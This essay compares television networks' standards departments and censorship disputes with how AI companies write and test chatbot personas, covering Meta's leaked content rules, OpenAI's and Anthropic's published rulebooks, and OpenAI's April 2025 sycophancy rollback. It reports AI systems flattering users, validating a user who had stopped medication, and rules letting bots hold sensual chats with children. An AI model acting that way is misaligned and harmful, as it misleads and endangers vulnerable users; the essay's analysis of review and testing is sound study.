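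Disputes over sex and its consequences lasted longer. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the novelist Dan Wakefield, who created *James at 15*, an NBC series about a teenager, quit in 1978 after losing a fight with the network's censors over one episode. In it, James sleeps with a girl for the first time. NBC would not let the characters mention birth control by name, so they had to talk about being "responsible". The rule was meant to protect young viewers, but it removed the scene's one piece of practical information. CBS's comedy *Maude* dealt with abortion in two episodes in November 1972, but two of the network's affiliates refused to carry them.

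Reviewers could also object to political dissent. In September 1967 CBS cut Pete Seeger's "Waist Deep in the Big Muddy", which viewers would have heard as an attack on the Vietnam War, from *The Smothers Brothers Comedy Hour*. The network let him sing it on the same programme five months later, but dropped the show in 1969 after a long quarrel over material. CBS could not easily have used the Code to justify the cut, since the Code encouraged stations to give opposing sides of public issues a fair hearing. But its drafters had factual discussion in mind and wanted stations to label such programmes clearly so that nobody would mistake them for entertainment, whereas a protest song in a comedy hour mixed political opinion with entertainment.

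### Censor or publisher

Writers called all this censorship. The networks usually answered that they were publishers, and that publishers choose what to publish. Television Quarterly (1969) published articles on taste from both sides that summer, by Richard Jencks of CBS and by the manager of the Smothers Brothers' companies.

The law allowed networks to refuse programmes. The Communications Act of 1934 denied the FCC "the power of censorship" and left programming decisions to private companies. Stations also had to answer for everything they aired, so it was reasonable to let them turn programmes down. But in practice, a writer rejected by one magazine could try many others, while someone with a television series had three national buyers with much the same rules.

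Minor (1961), in *Worthington Minor on Censorship*, complained about what review let through. He compared his own production of Eugene O'Neill's *The Iceman Cometh* with the violent gangster series *The Untouchables*, which the censors accepted. One might defend some of what censorship deplored, he wrote, "but who can defend the things it permits?" He also thought that the rules had produced stock characters. In daytime serials the wife was always a misunderstood tower of strength, and the husband was either a martyr or a well-meaning idiot. His point holds even though he was a producer with a grievance, and sponsors and tired writers surely contributed to those serials. A rule that only forbids things pushes writers towards whatever got through last time.

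A company that sells a chatbot has a stronger claim to be a publisher than CBS had, and less excuse for the words, because its own product composes them. In 2025, Reuters showed Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, a set of rules written by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. She distinguished between a company allowing a user to post something troubling and the company producing it itself.

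### Meta's worked examples

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots, according to the Reuters report carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025). Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

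The standards contained many worked examples, some of them sensible. A bot could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice with words such as "I recommend". If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, it could respond instead with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Other examples were odd. A bot could write an article alleging that a living British royal had chlamydia if it added that the claim was untrue. The document banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people for their protected characteristics, under which a bot could write a paragraph arguing that black people are "dumber than white people".

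The examples about children caused the scandal. They allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of the child's body was a masterpiece. They did not allow it to describe a child under 13 in terms that implied sexual desire.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors. The company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone conceded that the company's enforcement had been inconsistent and that it had still not revised other passages Reuters had questioned. Meta would not release the new version.

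The examples may have contradicted a policy written down elsewhere, but they seem less likely to have been slips. The document set the permitted remarks beside a forbidden one, so somebody had thought about where the line should go. The people who approved it may have read those pages and accepted them, or they may have approved 200 pages without reading every example. Reuters could not establish which. The second explanation would reflect less badly on the individuals, but it would mean that four kinds of expert signed off on rules for talking to children that at least some of them had not read. Markey (2025), a senator who had warned Meta about chatbots and minors two years earlier, took the approvals as evidence that the company was not treating the risk seriously.

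### How an example displaces its principle

Suppose a contractor has to score a chatbot's reply to a twelve-year-old. The policy forbids sexualising children, and the reply is affectionate in a way that makes the contractor uneasy but isn't explicit. The principle doesn't make clear whether such a reply is allowed, and the contractor may have hundreds more to score. If a worked example marked "acceptable" closely resembles the reply, the contractor can decide in seconds and point to the example if a supervisor disagrees. After enough decisions like this, contractors enforce the principle only against replies that the examples don't allow.

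Training can extend the effect, because the reward signal includes the contractor's score but not the contractor's unease or the unused policy. The model may then give similar replies in situations that no example described. So Stone could be right about Meta's policy, but the policy might still have had little influence on the bots. How closely Meta's contractors followed the examples is not public, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

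Helffrich's approval of "damn" in *Gatsby* was also an example, and producers evidently cited it when they wanted to use the word. But he had explained that he allowed the oath because it served a serious drama, and every later request still came to his department, so he could refuse Caesar without contradicting himself. When an example comes without a reason, the next person can judge new cases only by how closely they resemble it.

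### OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rulebooks

Meta's rules became public through a leak. Willison (2025) called them grim, but added that such documents are among the best available guides to how to expect these systems to behave, and he wanted companies to be more open about them. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their main documents and let anyone copy and reuse the text freely.

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec, which was first published in 2024 and has been revised several times. It ranks instructions by who gives them: OpenAI first, then the business that builds a product on the model, then the user. Nobody outside OpenAI can switch off the firmest rules, but a business or user may change the defaults, which include most of the rules on tone. Many invented exchanges show better and worse answers side by side, often with a comment explaining the difference. In December 2025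 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that rule out romantic role play with them, even when it isn't graphic.

Anthropic's constitution reads more like a long letter to the model. The January 2026 version is mainly the work of Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, with large contributions from her colleague Joe Carlsmith. It absolutely prohibits a few things, including helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and producing sexual material about children. For almost everything else, it gives reasons for the model to weigh. Anthropic chose this approach because of a concern similar to the problem with Meta's examples. If a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone is upset, even when that doesn't help the person, the model may learn that it is the sort of thing that puts protecting itself first.

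Both companies have asked outsiders for their views. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries about how a model should answer contentious questions, then changed some passages and declined to change others. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help draft a set of principles, which it used to train an experimental model. It also consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for the 2026 constitution. These consultations were more systematic than Helffrich's postbag, and survey respondents are less self-selected than people who write in to complain. But the outsiders only advised. Company employees chose the questions, decided which answers to accept and wrote the text, much as the broadcasters had written their own rules.

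With the Model Spec, a persona reviewer can often cite a particular line or example against a proposed change, as a network reader could cite the rule on criminal techniques, but staff may learn to match examples. The constitution's reasons should be more useful in unforeseen situations, but they make it harder to show that a change breaks a rule, and a product manager in a hurry can offer a different reading of "good judgement". Helffrich had the same freedom to interpret "good taste", and viewers got both *Dodsworth* and the Johnson films as a result.

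Even a clear rule has no effect until someone checks the product against it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the GPT-4o update that flattered ChatGPT's users.

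## How a script is read and how a persona is tested

Network reviewers checked programmes mostly by reading scripts, and they read the same episode several times. Executives from ABC and NBC explained the routine in Washington in October 1968. Assassins had killed Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy earlier that year, and many people were blaming television for violence, so the executives had good reason to make the process sound thorough. Still, the surviving drafts and notes fit their account fairly well.

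AI companies review a persona by sampling what it says. OpenAI did this in four ways before it updated ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, but the new version flattered people so much that the company had to withdraw it within days. A year later, Anthropic tested one line of instructions for weeks without noticing that the line made a coding tool worse.

### One episode, from outline to final print

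NBC's standards department had 37 people in 1968, in New York and in Burbank, California, and each editor handled one or more programmes. The papers for one *Star Trek* episode, "The Alternative Factor", suggest how much there was to read. The Online Archive of California's *Finding aid for the Gene Roddenberry Star Trek Television Series Collection* lists three treatments (prose summaries of the story) from August and September 1966, a 66-page first draft of the script from mid-October, and 103 loose pages of revisions. Some of those pages probably replaced one another, but an editor who had read only the October draft could have missed a good deal of the episode.

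According to Robert Kasmire, the NBC vice president responsible for the department, an editor dealt with an episode at six points:

1. **Outline.** The editor warned the producer about anything likely to cause trouble, before anyone had written dialogue.
2. **Script.** The editor checked whether the plot or the characters needed each action scene, and sent the producer a formal report.
3. **Shooting script.** The editor went through the version the crew would actually use, and ordered cuts or suggested other ways to do a scene.
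4. **Filming.** Someone from the standards or programme department watched the crew film any scene that might be a problem.
5. **First edited version.** The editor compared the film with the earlier notes and the changes the producer had agreed to.
6. **Finished print.** The editor watched it again and gave final approval.

NBC had added the fourth step only that summer, so "The Alternative Factor" went without it. Kasmire added it because a director could give a scene a different tone from the script's. An editor who first noticed this in the screening room could do little except cut the sequence, but an editor on the set could ask the director to try it another way.

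ABC worked in much the same way and also gave its affiliates a chance to object. It mailed them a written description of each evening episode seven to ten days before broadcast, and played upcoming programmes to them over a closed circuit for four or five hours a week.

The routine did not suit live shows or cinema films. Review of a live show effectively ended at the last rehearsal. According to EBSCO's *Saturday Night Live and Censorship*, NBC later put a standards editor in the show's control room, much like the earlier engineer at WJZ with his hand on the switch. Cinema films arrived finished. NBC had reviewed about 585 of them since 1961 and rejected 94, or 16 percent, a far higher rate than its later one for commercials. Film studios had not been working to a network's rules, but it must also have mattered that an editor could by then ask only for cuts.

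According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, network editors in later years no longer reviewed every episode of a series once it was established.

### What a script note asked for

Script notes were short and specific. ABC's editor sent this one about an episode of *The Avengers*, a British spy series: "Please do not detail or show closeup on the strangling of Mr. Rose." The editor allowed the strangling and objected only to showing it closely. Under another note, the movements and expressions of a man fighting a boa constrictor could "only be approved after screening unless avoided for the most part". The producer could play the struggle down and be fairly sure of approval, or film it as he liked and risk having it rejected.

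Alfred Schneider, ABC's chief censor, told a lawyer that the standard his editors applied to such scenes was very difficult to put into words. An editor had to know the policy against violence for its own sake and decide whether a blow belonged in the story or was "just thrown in". An editor would also be stricter with *Land of the Giants*, which children watched at half past seven, than with a programme at ten. Sometimes the producer filmed a scene two or three ways and the editor chose between them in the screening room. Schneider openly called this "subjective judgment". *Changing standards* found that the networks' rules became less stable over time, as written standards gave way to oral guidelines.

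Because censors asked for specific changes in their notes, producers could offer alternatives. The censors interviewed for *Changing standards* described their work as negotiation and collaboration, and the changes NBC made in 1968 look like results of bargaining. Producers shortened fights, removed gunshots from the soundtrack, or showed a death only through the faces of onlookers.

Some changes were to the characters themselves. The private detective hero of *The Outsider*, a new series, no longer carried a gun after the crew had filmed two episodes. In *The Name of the Game*, with NBC's encouragement, the producers gave a crusading magazine publisher a philosophical objection to violence. That is about as close as a standards office came to editing a persona, since the change would affect everything the publisher did from then on.

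The most famous surviving note from this period is probably NBC's memo about the kiss between Captain Kirk and Lieutenant Uhura in the *Star Trek* episode "Plato's Stepchildren". In it, the network made specific requests about how to handle the kiss, according to The Trek Files (2018), a podcast about Gene Roddenberry's archive. The kiss stayed in, so here too the network was negotiating how the material was presented.

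Other notes gave producers less choice. According to *Alfred Schneider*, the Television Academy's interview with the former censor, ABC told Susan Harris, the writer and producer of the comedy *Soap*, to cut a scene in which women discussed sex. At NBC, a producer who would not accept a note could take it to the editor's supervisor. If the supervisor agreed with the editor, the producer had few good options, because an episode could not air without final approval. NBC sometimes scrapped whole episodes. More often, presumably, the two sides settled, because the producer wanted to be paid and the network needed a program to fill the hour.

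### OpenAI's four checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company reviewed a persona and misjudged it. The company wrote the account a week after the failure, and outsiders can't check most of it, but much of it was against the company's interest to admit.

OpenAI had released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Before each update, staff checked the new version in four ways.

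| Check | What staff do | Result for the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Score the model's answers on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, though none tested for sycophancy |
| Spot checks | Experienced model designers talk to the model at length | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Test mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and for bad answers about suicide or health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
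| A/B test | Give the new version to a small number of users and compare ratings, preferences and use | Users seemed to like it |

At OpenAI, only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and they mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model. The company also measured how often the model made things up or deceived users, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and models' tendency to mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

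The update that passed these checks praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Both examples come from user reports collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The problem was much worse than excessive compliments, since OpenAI itself said that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

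### How good changes combined badly

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

OpenAI explained the feedback change most fully. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the reward signals used in training. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something has gone wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

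A toy example shows how this can happen without any single change looking bad. Suppose training compares a candid reply with a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 8 out of 10 and the flattering reply 6, while users' clicks score them 5 and 9. At first the primary signal counts for 80 percent of the total score. Then two separate changes each shift 10 percent of the total weight to the clicks.

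| Weight of primary signal / clicks | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 (before) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 70 / 30 (either change alone) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 60 / 40 (both changes) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

These numbers are invented, and real training adjusts a model gradually over a huge number of replies. But a team that tested either change alone would correctly find that training still favoured candour. To see the order reverse, the team would have to test both changes together and measure candour.

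OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before releasing it. The system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more simply to too much attention to short-term feedback.

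### Why "slightly off" lost

OpenAI's staff knew before launching the update that some testers were uneasy about it. The company described the choice as whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when its evaluations and A/B test results were good. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

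OpenAI's decision to release the update is easy to understand. The testers had only a feeling to set against the numbers from the evaluations and the A/B test. They also hadn't identified the fault as sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had been discussing in GPT-4o for some time. Some of the testers were bothered by a change in tone and style, and anyone defending the release could point out that a new tone was partly the purpose of the update.

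But the A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The test measured, among other things, how often users clicked thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained the model on users' thumbs-up clicks. A good result partly confirmed that the training had worked, but couldn't show that it had been a good idea. A larger test would not have fixed this, because it would have measured the same things, only more precisely.

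OpenAI already had reason to distrust good ratings for a more agreeable model. Georgetown Law's brief cites 2023 research by Anthropic, which found that models trained to predict human preferences often rated a convincing answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a correct one.

The evaluations had a different weakness. They can only reveal a fault that somebody has thought of and written prompts for, so good scores on other tests don't show whether a model is sycophantic. Public sets of test prompts for sycophancy existed, and if OpenAI had run one, its testers might have had a score of their own to weigh against the A/B result.

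ABC's editor was in a better position with the boa constrictor scene than OpenAI's testers were. He only suspected that the scene would be too frightening, but he could set a condition, and the producer then had to satisfy him. OpenAI describes a choice between release and no release and mentions no intermediate step, such as a week for the uneasy testers to try to work out what was bothering them. Spot checks will always be subjective, as Schneider's were, and the testers will sometimes be wrong. A company that wants to use their judgment has to give them time to make it more definite.

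Georgetown Law's brief also cites a Financial Times report from two weeks earlier that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and money it spent on safety testing. The cuts may have made staff quicker to discount a vague warning. They don't explain the decision by themselves, since the testers had already found something and the company had heard them.

### The rollback and the promise

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the reactions over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about another 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. The prompt edit was the quickest remedy, but it was made under pressure, and OpenAI doesn't say how much testing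 it received.

The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. It now promised to announce even small updates, add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to spot checks. Most importantly, it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up answers as reasons to block a launch. It committed to stopping a release on the basis of testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", a rule that would have allowed someone to stop the April update.

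In July 2025 four former government technologists examined OpenAI's commitments for Georgetown Law and concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept the promise. OpenAI had published summaries of its fixes but no technical details, and had not arranged for independent verification. The technologists also asked who had been accountable for authorising the April release, which OpenAI had not said.

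It is hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise, partly because there would be little evidence if it had. If testers stop a launch, users go on talking to the old model. The promise also doesn't specify how much unease among testers is enough to stop a launch, so OpenAI could weigh their opinions seriously, release the model anyway and still fairly say that it had followed its new process. The spread of goblins through later models doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the promise either, since few people would hold back a launch for that reason.

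### Twenty-five words between tool calls

OpenAI's failure involved a retrained model and a warning that staff had heard. Anthropic's failure a year later came from one line in a system prompt that nobody seems to have had doubts about.

Claude Code is a tool that writes and edits software on a user's instructions. Between "tool calls", in which it opens a file or runs a program, it usually writes something about what it is doing. Claude Opus 4.7, a model that Anthropic was about to release, wrote a lot. This made it better at hard problems, but Anthropic's staff looked for ways to make it briefer. One was a new line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and the final answer to 100, unless the task needed more detail.

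Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that staff tested the prompt line for several weeks and saw no drop on any of their evaluations. They released it with the new model on 16 April 2026. When they later investigated user complaints, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

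A 3 percent drop on one test is modest, and Anthropic did not publish what the test measured. A company that runs enough evaluations will find one that falls by chance. Finding the same drop in two models makes chance less likely, and Anthropic was convinced enough to call the effect on Claude Code's intelligence "outsized". It also said the line hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, and OpenAI had the same difficulty with its training changes.

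Anthropic didn't explain the mechanism, but a plausible one is that the 25-word limit cuts some of the model's working as well as its chatter. When a model writes out what it has found and what it will try next, it can use those words in the following step. Yet the line in the prompt appears to be about manners, much as OpenAI's instruction about users' names did.

Two other changes made the problem harder to diagnose. In March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, and a separate bug had made it lose its earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for more than an hour. That bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's daily use of the product. Complaints began in early March, but at first they looked like the usual variation in feedback, and neither the evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems.

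One reason was that many staff were not using the same version as customers. Some had experimental features turned on, and one unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions. They were like a network editor reading pages that the writers had already replaced. Anthropic said that users who sent in specific examples made it possible to find the faults.

Afterwards Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It would also keep testing what each line contributed, have more staff use the public version, and gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. This much work is probably justified even for a one-sentence change, because that sentence goes into every conversation.

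### How many conversations it takes

Some faults get past good testers because the testers haven't had enough conversations. The figures below are hypothetical.

If a persona does something bad in a fraction *p* of its conversations, the chance that a tester sees it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, the tester needs about 3/*p* conversations. That is about 3,000 for a fault that appears once in a thousand conversations, and about 30,000 for one that appears once in ten thousand.

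If ten testers have thirty conversations each, they have only a 26 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand. About three times out of four, they will honestly report that they found nothing. According to OpenAI, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If each had a single conversation, the same fault would appear about 500,000 times in a week. Users don't have to be better than the testers at noticing it, because there are far more of them, and some will make it public by posting screenshots.

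Seeing a fault once is also not enough to show that a new version is worse than the old one, because the old one may have had the same fault. For that, a company has to compare rates. Suppose the old version flatters a user's bad idea in 1 percent of conversations and the new version does so in 2 percent. The usual approximation for the number of conversations needed from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

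where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that if the versions were really the same, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 1 and 2 percent, *n* comes to about 2,300 conversations per version. For 0.1 and 0.2 percent it is about 23,500.

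An A/B test can easily supply that many conversations. A person or program then has to decide whether each one contains the fault, which is harder. Thumbs-up clicks don't record this, and when the fault is flattery, users may click thumbs-up more often on the replies that contain it.

The same formula may help explain how Anthropic's evaluations could have missed a real drop. Suppose a prompt edit lowers the pass rate on a coding test from 70 percent to 67. Reliably detecting that drop would take about 3,800 attempts with each version of the prompt. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number, sometimes by a lot, but a test with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss it.

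All these calculations assume that the testers' conversations are a fair sample of the users', which they rarely are. Testers are at work and in good health, and they are mostly talking to the model for the first time that day, about something they have made up. Suppose that one user in a thousand is losing touch with reality, and that the persona encourages the delusion in 1 percent of those users' conversations. If everyone talks to it equally often, the fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, and a random sample would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of including it. A tester who knew to imitate such users, and could do so convincingly, would need only about 300 for the same chance.

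The change in GPT-4o was probably large, since some testers noticed a difference in ordinary use and users were complaining within a couple of days. Rarity therefore does not explain what happened. Large changes can be detected with few test prompts. If the old model endorsed 20 percent of a set of foolish business plans and the new one endorsed 40 percent, then by the same formula about 80 plans would have been enough to tell them apart. A tester who felt that something was slightly off could have written those in an afternoon.

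## Who can overrule the reviewer

If one of OpenAI's uneasy testers had written those prompts in April 2025 and got a clear result, someone more senior would still have decided whether to release the update. The value of a reviewer's objection depends a good deal on who makes that decision and whether anyone else hears about it.

People usually say that a reviewer needs independence. In 1968 President Johnson set up the National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence, whose staff reported in 1969 that ABC, CBS and NBC each had a standards department with "independent authority" to review scripts, rough cuts and finished films. The staff did not say whom the departments were independent of. An NBC editor could certainly refuse a producer, but it is much less clear that the editor's department could refuse the president of NBC.

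### Five questions about independence

A company can call any office independent, so it helps to ask for facts that somebody could look up.

1. Who appoints and removes the head of the office? If the executive in charge of programmes can dismiss the chief censor, the censor will remember it when refusing one of that executive's programmes.
2. Who sets the budget? An executive who never overrules a reviewer can still leave the office with too few people to read everything.
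3. Who may override a decision? If any product manager can go ahead despite an objection, the office only gives advice.
4. Does anyone record the overrides? Without a record, nobody can count them later or check which ones ended badly.
5. Who outside the product line sees that record? The product line is everyone whose success the company measures by the product's, from the producer or product manager up to the executive in charge of them.

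The purpose of these questions is to find out whether an executive who overrules a reviewer has to do it openly and under his or her own name. Executives still need the power to overrule, because someone has to answer for the company as a whole and because reviewers make mistakes that would otherwise stand. CBS, for example, cut Pete Seeger's song in 1967, and within five months the decision looked bad enough that the network reversed it.

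### To whom the networks' censors answered

ABC's standards office is the best documented, because its chief censor, Alfred Schneider, wrote a memoir, *The Gatekeeper*, and recorded an oral history. He came from the business side. According to the Television Academy's summary of the interview, he started in ABC's legal department, negotiated contracts there and at CBS, and then became assistant to Louis Cowan, the quiz show producer who ran CBS's television network. Back at ABC, he worked on standards questions with Leonard Goldenson, the company's founder. A censor who could talk to the founder had some protection from the executives who bought programmes. But access isn't the same as a reporting line, and Goldenson also wanted the network to make money.

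In his memoir, Schneider calls the censor "a guardian of the public interest", according to Harvard Law School's magazine. Much of the job was persuasion. He spent his days adjusting scripts and "cajoling and beseeching" the people who made the shows. He nearly came to blows with Danny Arnold, the creator of the police comedy *Barney Miller*, after refusing to let the characters say "hell" and "damn". Arnold had the authority to throw him off the set, and did, but he still needed ABC to broadcast the episode.

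Schneider also told the Television Academy how an episode of the drama *Bus Stop* in the early 1960s led to the downfall of ABC's president, Oliver Treyz. It is unclear whether the standards office had objected to the episode. Either way, his downfall gave later ABC presidents a good reason to yield to the standards office in some disputes.

The reporting line at CBS is harder to trace. In 1960 Tankersley, who later ran the department, set out its policy on violence in a memorandum to his superior, and CBS reissued the memorandum in March 1968. The commission's staff quoted it at length without giving the superior's name or post. Decades later, according to Next TV's *Anschell To Head Standards and Practices for CBS*, the executive vice president for planning, policy and government affairs held the job, and after he retired it went to the general counsel of CBS's television business. Neither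 man had to fill the schedule or attract an audience, so both had the kind of distance the five questions are meant to identify. Their other duties suggest, though, that CBS wanted the office to keep it out of trouble with the law and with Washington.

Robert Kasmire, a vice president, ran NBC's standards department in 1968, and a producer who disliked a script note could appeal to the editor's supervisor. It is unknown whom Kasmire answered to, how often his superiors reversed him, or who set the standards budget at any of the three networks. Whoever set those budgets had a great deal of power, as the sharp cuts of the 1980s showed.

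Some of the most important decisions never reached the censors. The departments had a say in how each programme handled its material, but not in the mix of programmes in the schedule. The commission's staff looked at the CBS editors' notes on *The Wild Wild West*, a series about secret agents. The editors had counted 153 violent incidents in 22 episodes, or about seven in each. They asked for the hero to shove a man rather than hurl him, and to sneak past a guard instead of knocking him out. But nobody had the authority to object that CBS had bought too many programmes of this kind, so the programming executives didn't need to override anyone on that point.

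CBS's editors reported on each programme's violent incidents, and also on its animals, drinking, smoking, gambling and profanity. The commission's staff could not find out whether producers had followed the offices' notes, though they thought there was some evidence from the past that producers did not always comply. A producer who ignored a note without consequences had in effect overruled the reviewer, and a report on the programme's content would not have shown this.

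Outsiders rarely saw any of this. The industry's association held its hearings on breaches of the Television Code in private, kept the correspondence confidential and had no procedure for announcing that a station had broken the rules. The commission's staff read the networks' notes because the commission was a presidential inquiry that could issue subpoenas.

The sociologist Otto Larsen told the National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence, in testimony printed in its *Mass Media Hearings*, that the networks' censors were "agents of the public in the interests of the media". He thought this position must be very uncomfortable. As far as he could see, their working question was "will this keep us out of trouble?" He suggested that if public representatives took an interest in the censors' work and gave it some legitimacy, the censors might become more responsive to the general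 good.

No law required a network to have a standards office. In 2001, five of the six major broadcast networks employed a standards executive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UPN Goes Without Standards Executive* (2001). The sixth, UPN, relied on its chief operating officer and chief financial officer to filter its programmes, so management had no separate reviewers to overrule.

### The Smothers Brothers and the late tape

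The quarrel between CBS and the Smothers Brothers is usually described as a fight between comedians and censors, but it also shows how managers can use a review procedure for their own purposes.

By the third season of *The Smothers Brothers Comedy Hour*, CBS was demanding to see each episode well before it aired. Neatorama's *The Smothers Brothers Comedy Hour* (2015) reports that on 9 March 1969 the network replaced a new episode featuring the folk singer Joan Baez with a repeat, saying the tape had not arrived in time. In the new episode, Baez spoke about her husband's arrest for resisting the draft. John Barrett, who managed the brothers' companies, complained in Television Quarterly that the network had denied her fifteen seconds to explain it.

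On 4 April CBS cancelled the series. The network's president, Robert Wood, said that the brothers had not submitted a tape of the next programme in time for review, according to the Television Academy's *The Smothers Brothers Comedy Hour*. CBS also objected to a comic sermon on the tape, in which the comedian David Steinberg had Jonah swallowed by a giant guppy.

Time's *Censorship* called this a rationale that "just about nobody believed" and gave Tom Smothers's reply. He said that the contract contained no Wednesday deadline, that the tape had reached CBS's Los Angeles office on the Wednesday anyway, and that the brothers had agreed to take the sermon out. He thought that CBS wanted to get out of a $4.5 million contract without paying, and that it had waited until the other networks could no longer fit the show into their autumn schedules.

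CBS had a real grievance. Salon (2025) recounts that Tom Smothers responded to the censors by becoming, in his words, "extra stubborn", and habitually sent in the master tape too late for a proper review. Richard Jencks, the president of the CBS/Broadcast Group, rightly told the network's affiliates that May that the relationship could not work if Program Practices saw a show only after it was finished. The previous summer, NBC had begun sending people to watch filming, for much the same reason.

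But a late tape calls for a smaller remedy than cancellation. The network could have held the episode back and shown a repeat, as it had done in March. If Tom Smothers was telling the truth about the sermon, Program Practices had already obtained the cut it wanted, and review had worked. Dropping a series that CBS had renewed for another season was a business decision, and neither of the executives linked to it, Wood and William Paley, was a censor. Neatorama attributes the decision to Paley, the head of the company, and dates it to June, although Wood had announced it two months earlier.

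Jencks denied that falling ratings had anything to do with it, or that CBS was shielding Senator John Pastore from the brothers' jokes. He said that standards of taste depended on performers being willing to follow "certain reasonable procedures". In the same speech he said that someone had to judge "the difference between entertainment and propaganda", plainly meaning the network. Tom Smothers had pointed out that nobody went after Bob Hope for his views on the war. Jencks did not address the comparison in his article. In Barrett's version of the charge, CBS's censors cared more about who was speaking than about what was said.

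The brothers sued for breach of contract and won in 1973. Their win supports their reading of the contract, but it doesn't settle CBS's motive. Stephanie Harrington thought the only available explanation was the executives' alarm at the brothers' insistence on being relevant (*Smothers Brothers Fired For Being Too Damn Funny*, Village Voice, April 1969).

In the Smothers case, managers wanted something off the air, and a missed review deadline gave them a reason that sounded neutral. Most discussion of independence is instead about protecting reviewers from managers who want to release something. A Program Practices log open to readers outside the network would have helped check at least two of Tom Smothers's points, one about a deadline and the other about the day a tape arrived. It would also have shown whether the censors had asked for anything more than a cut.

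### A presenter's agent in charge of compliance

On 18 October 2008, BBC Radio 2 broadcast a programme in which the comedian Russell Brand and his guest, the presenter Jonathan Ross, left messages on the actor Andrew Sachs's answering machine. They said that Brand had had a sexual relationship with Sachs's granddaughter. Neither she nor Sachs had agreed to the broadcast. The programme was prerecorded, so the BBC could hear it before broadcast. The following week's edition returned to the subject.

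Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the BBC £150,000: £80,000 for invading the family's privacy and £70,000 for harm and offence. Its investigators found that the programme had been through something resembling compliance, the British term for checking a programme against editorial rules before broadcast, but the problem was who had done the checking.

The BBC had handed the series to an independent company that Brand partly owned, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The executive producer, who was responsible for compliance, was a senior figure at the agency that represented Brand. The person whose job was to refuse Brand's material therefore had a financial interest in Brand's career. World Screen's *Ofcom Fines the BBC £150,000 for Phone Prank Scandal* adds that this producer had not attended the BBC compliance course required by the contract and had not signed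 the compliance forms for either programme.

The show's line producer was a BBC employee, but he was not much more independent, because he was on part-time loan to Brand's company. RadioToday's *BBC Radio Branded over Sachsgate* reports that Ofcom called this an unacceptable conflict of interest. It was unclear who at the BBC had editorial oversight of the series, and no senior manager at Radio 2 listened to the whole first programme before it aired.

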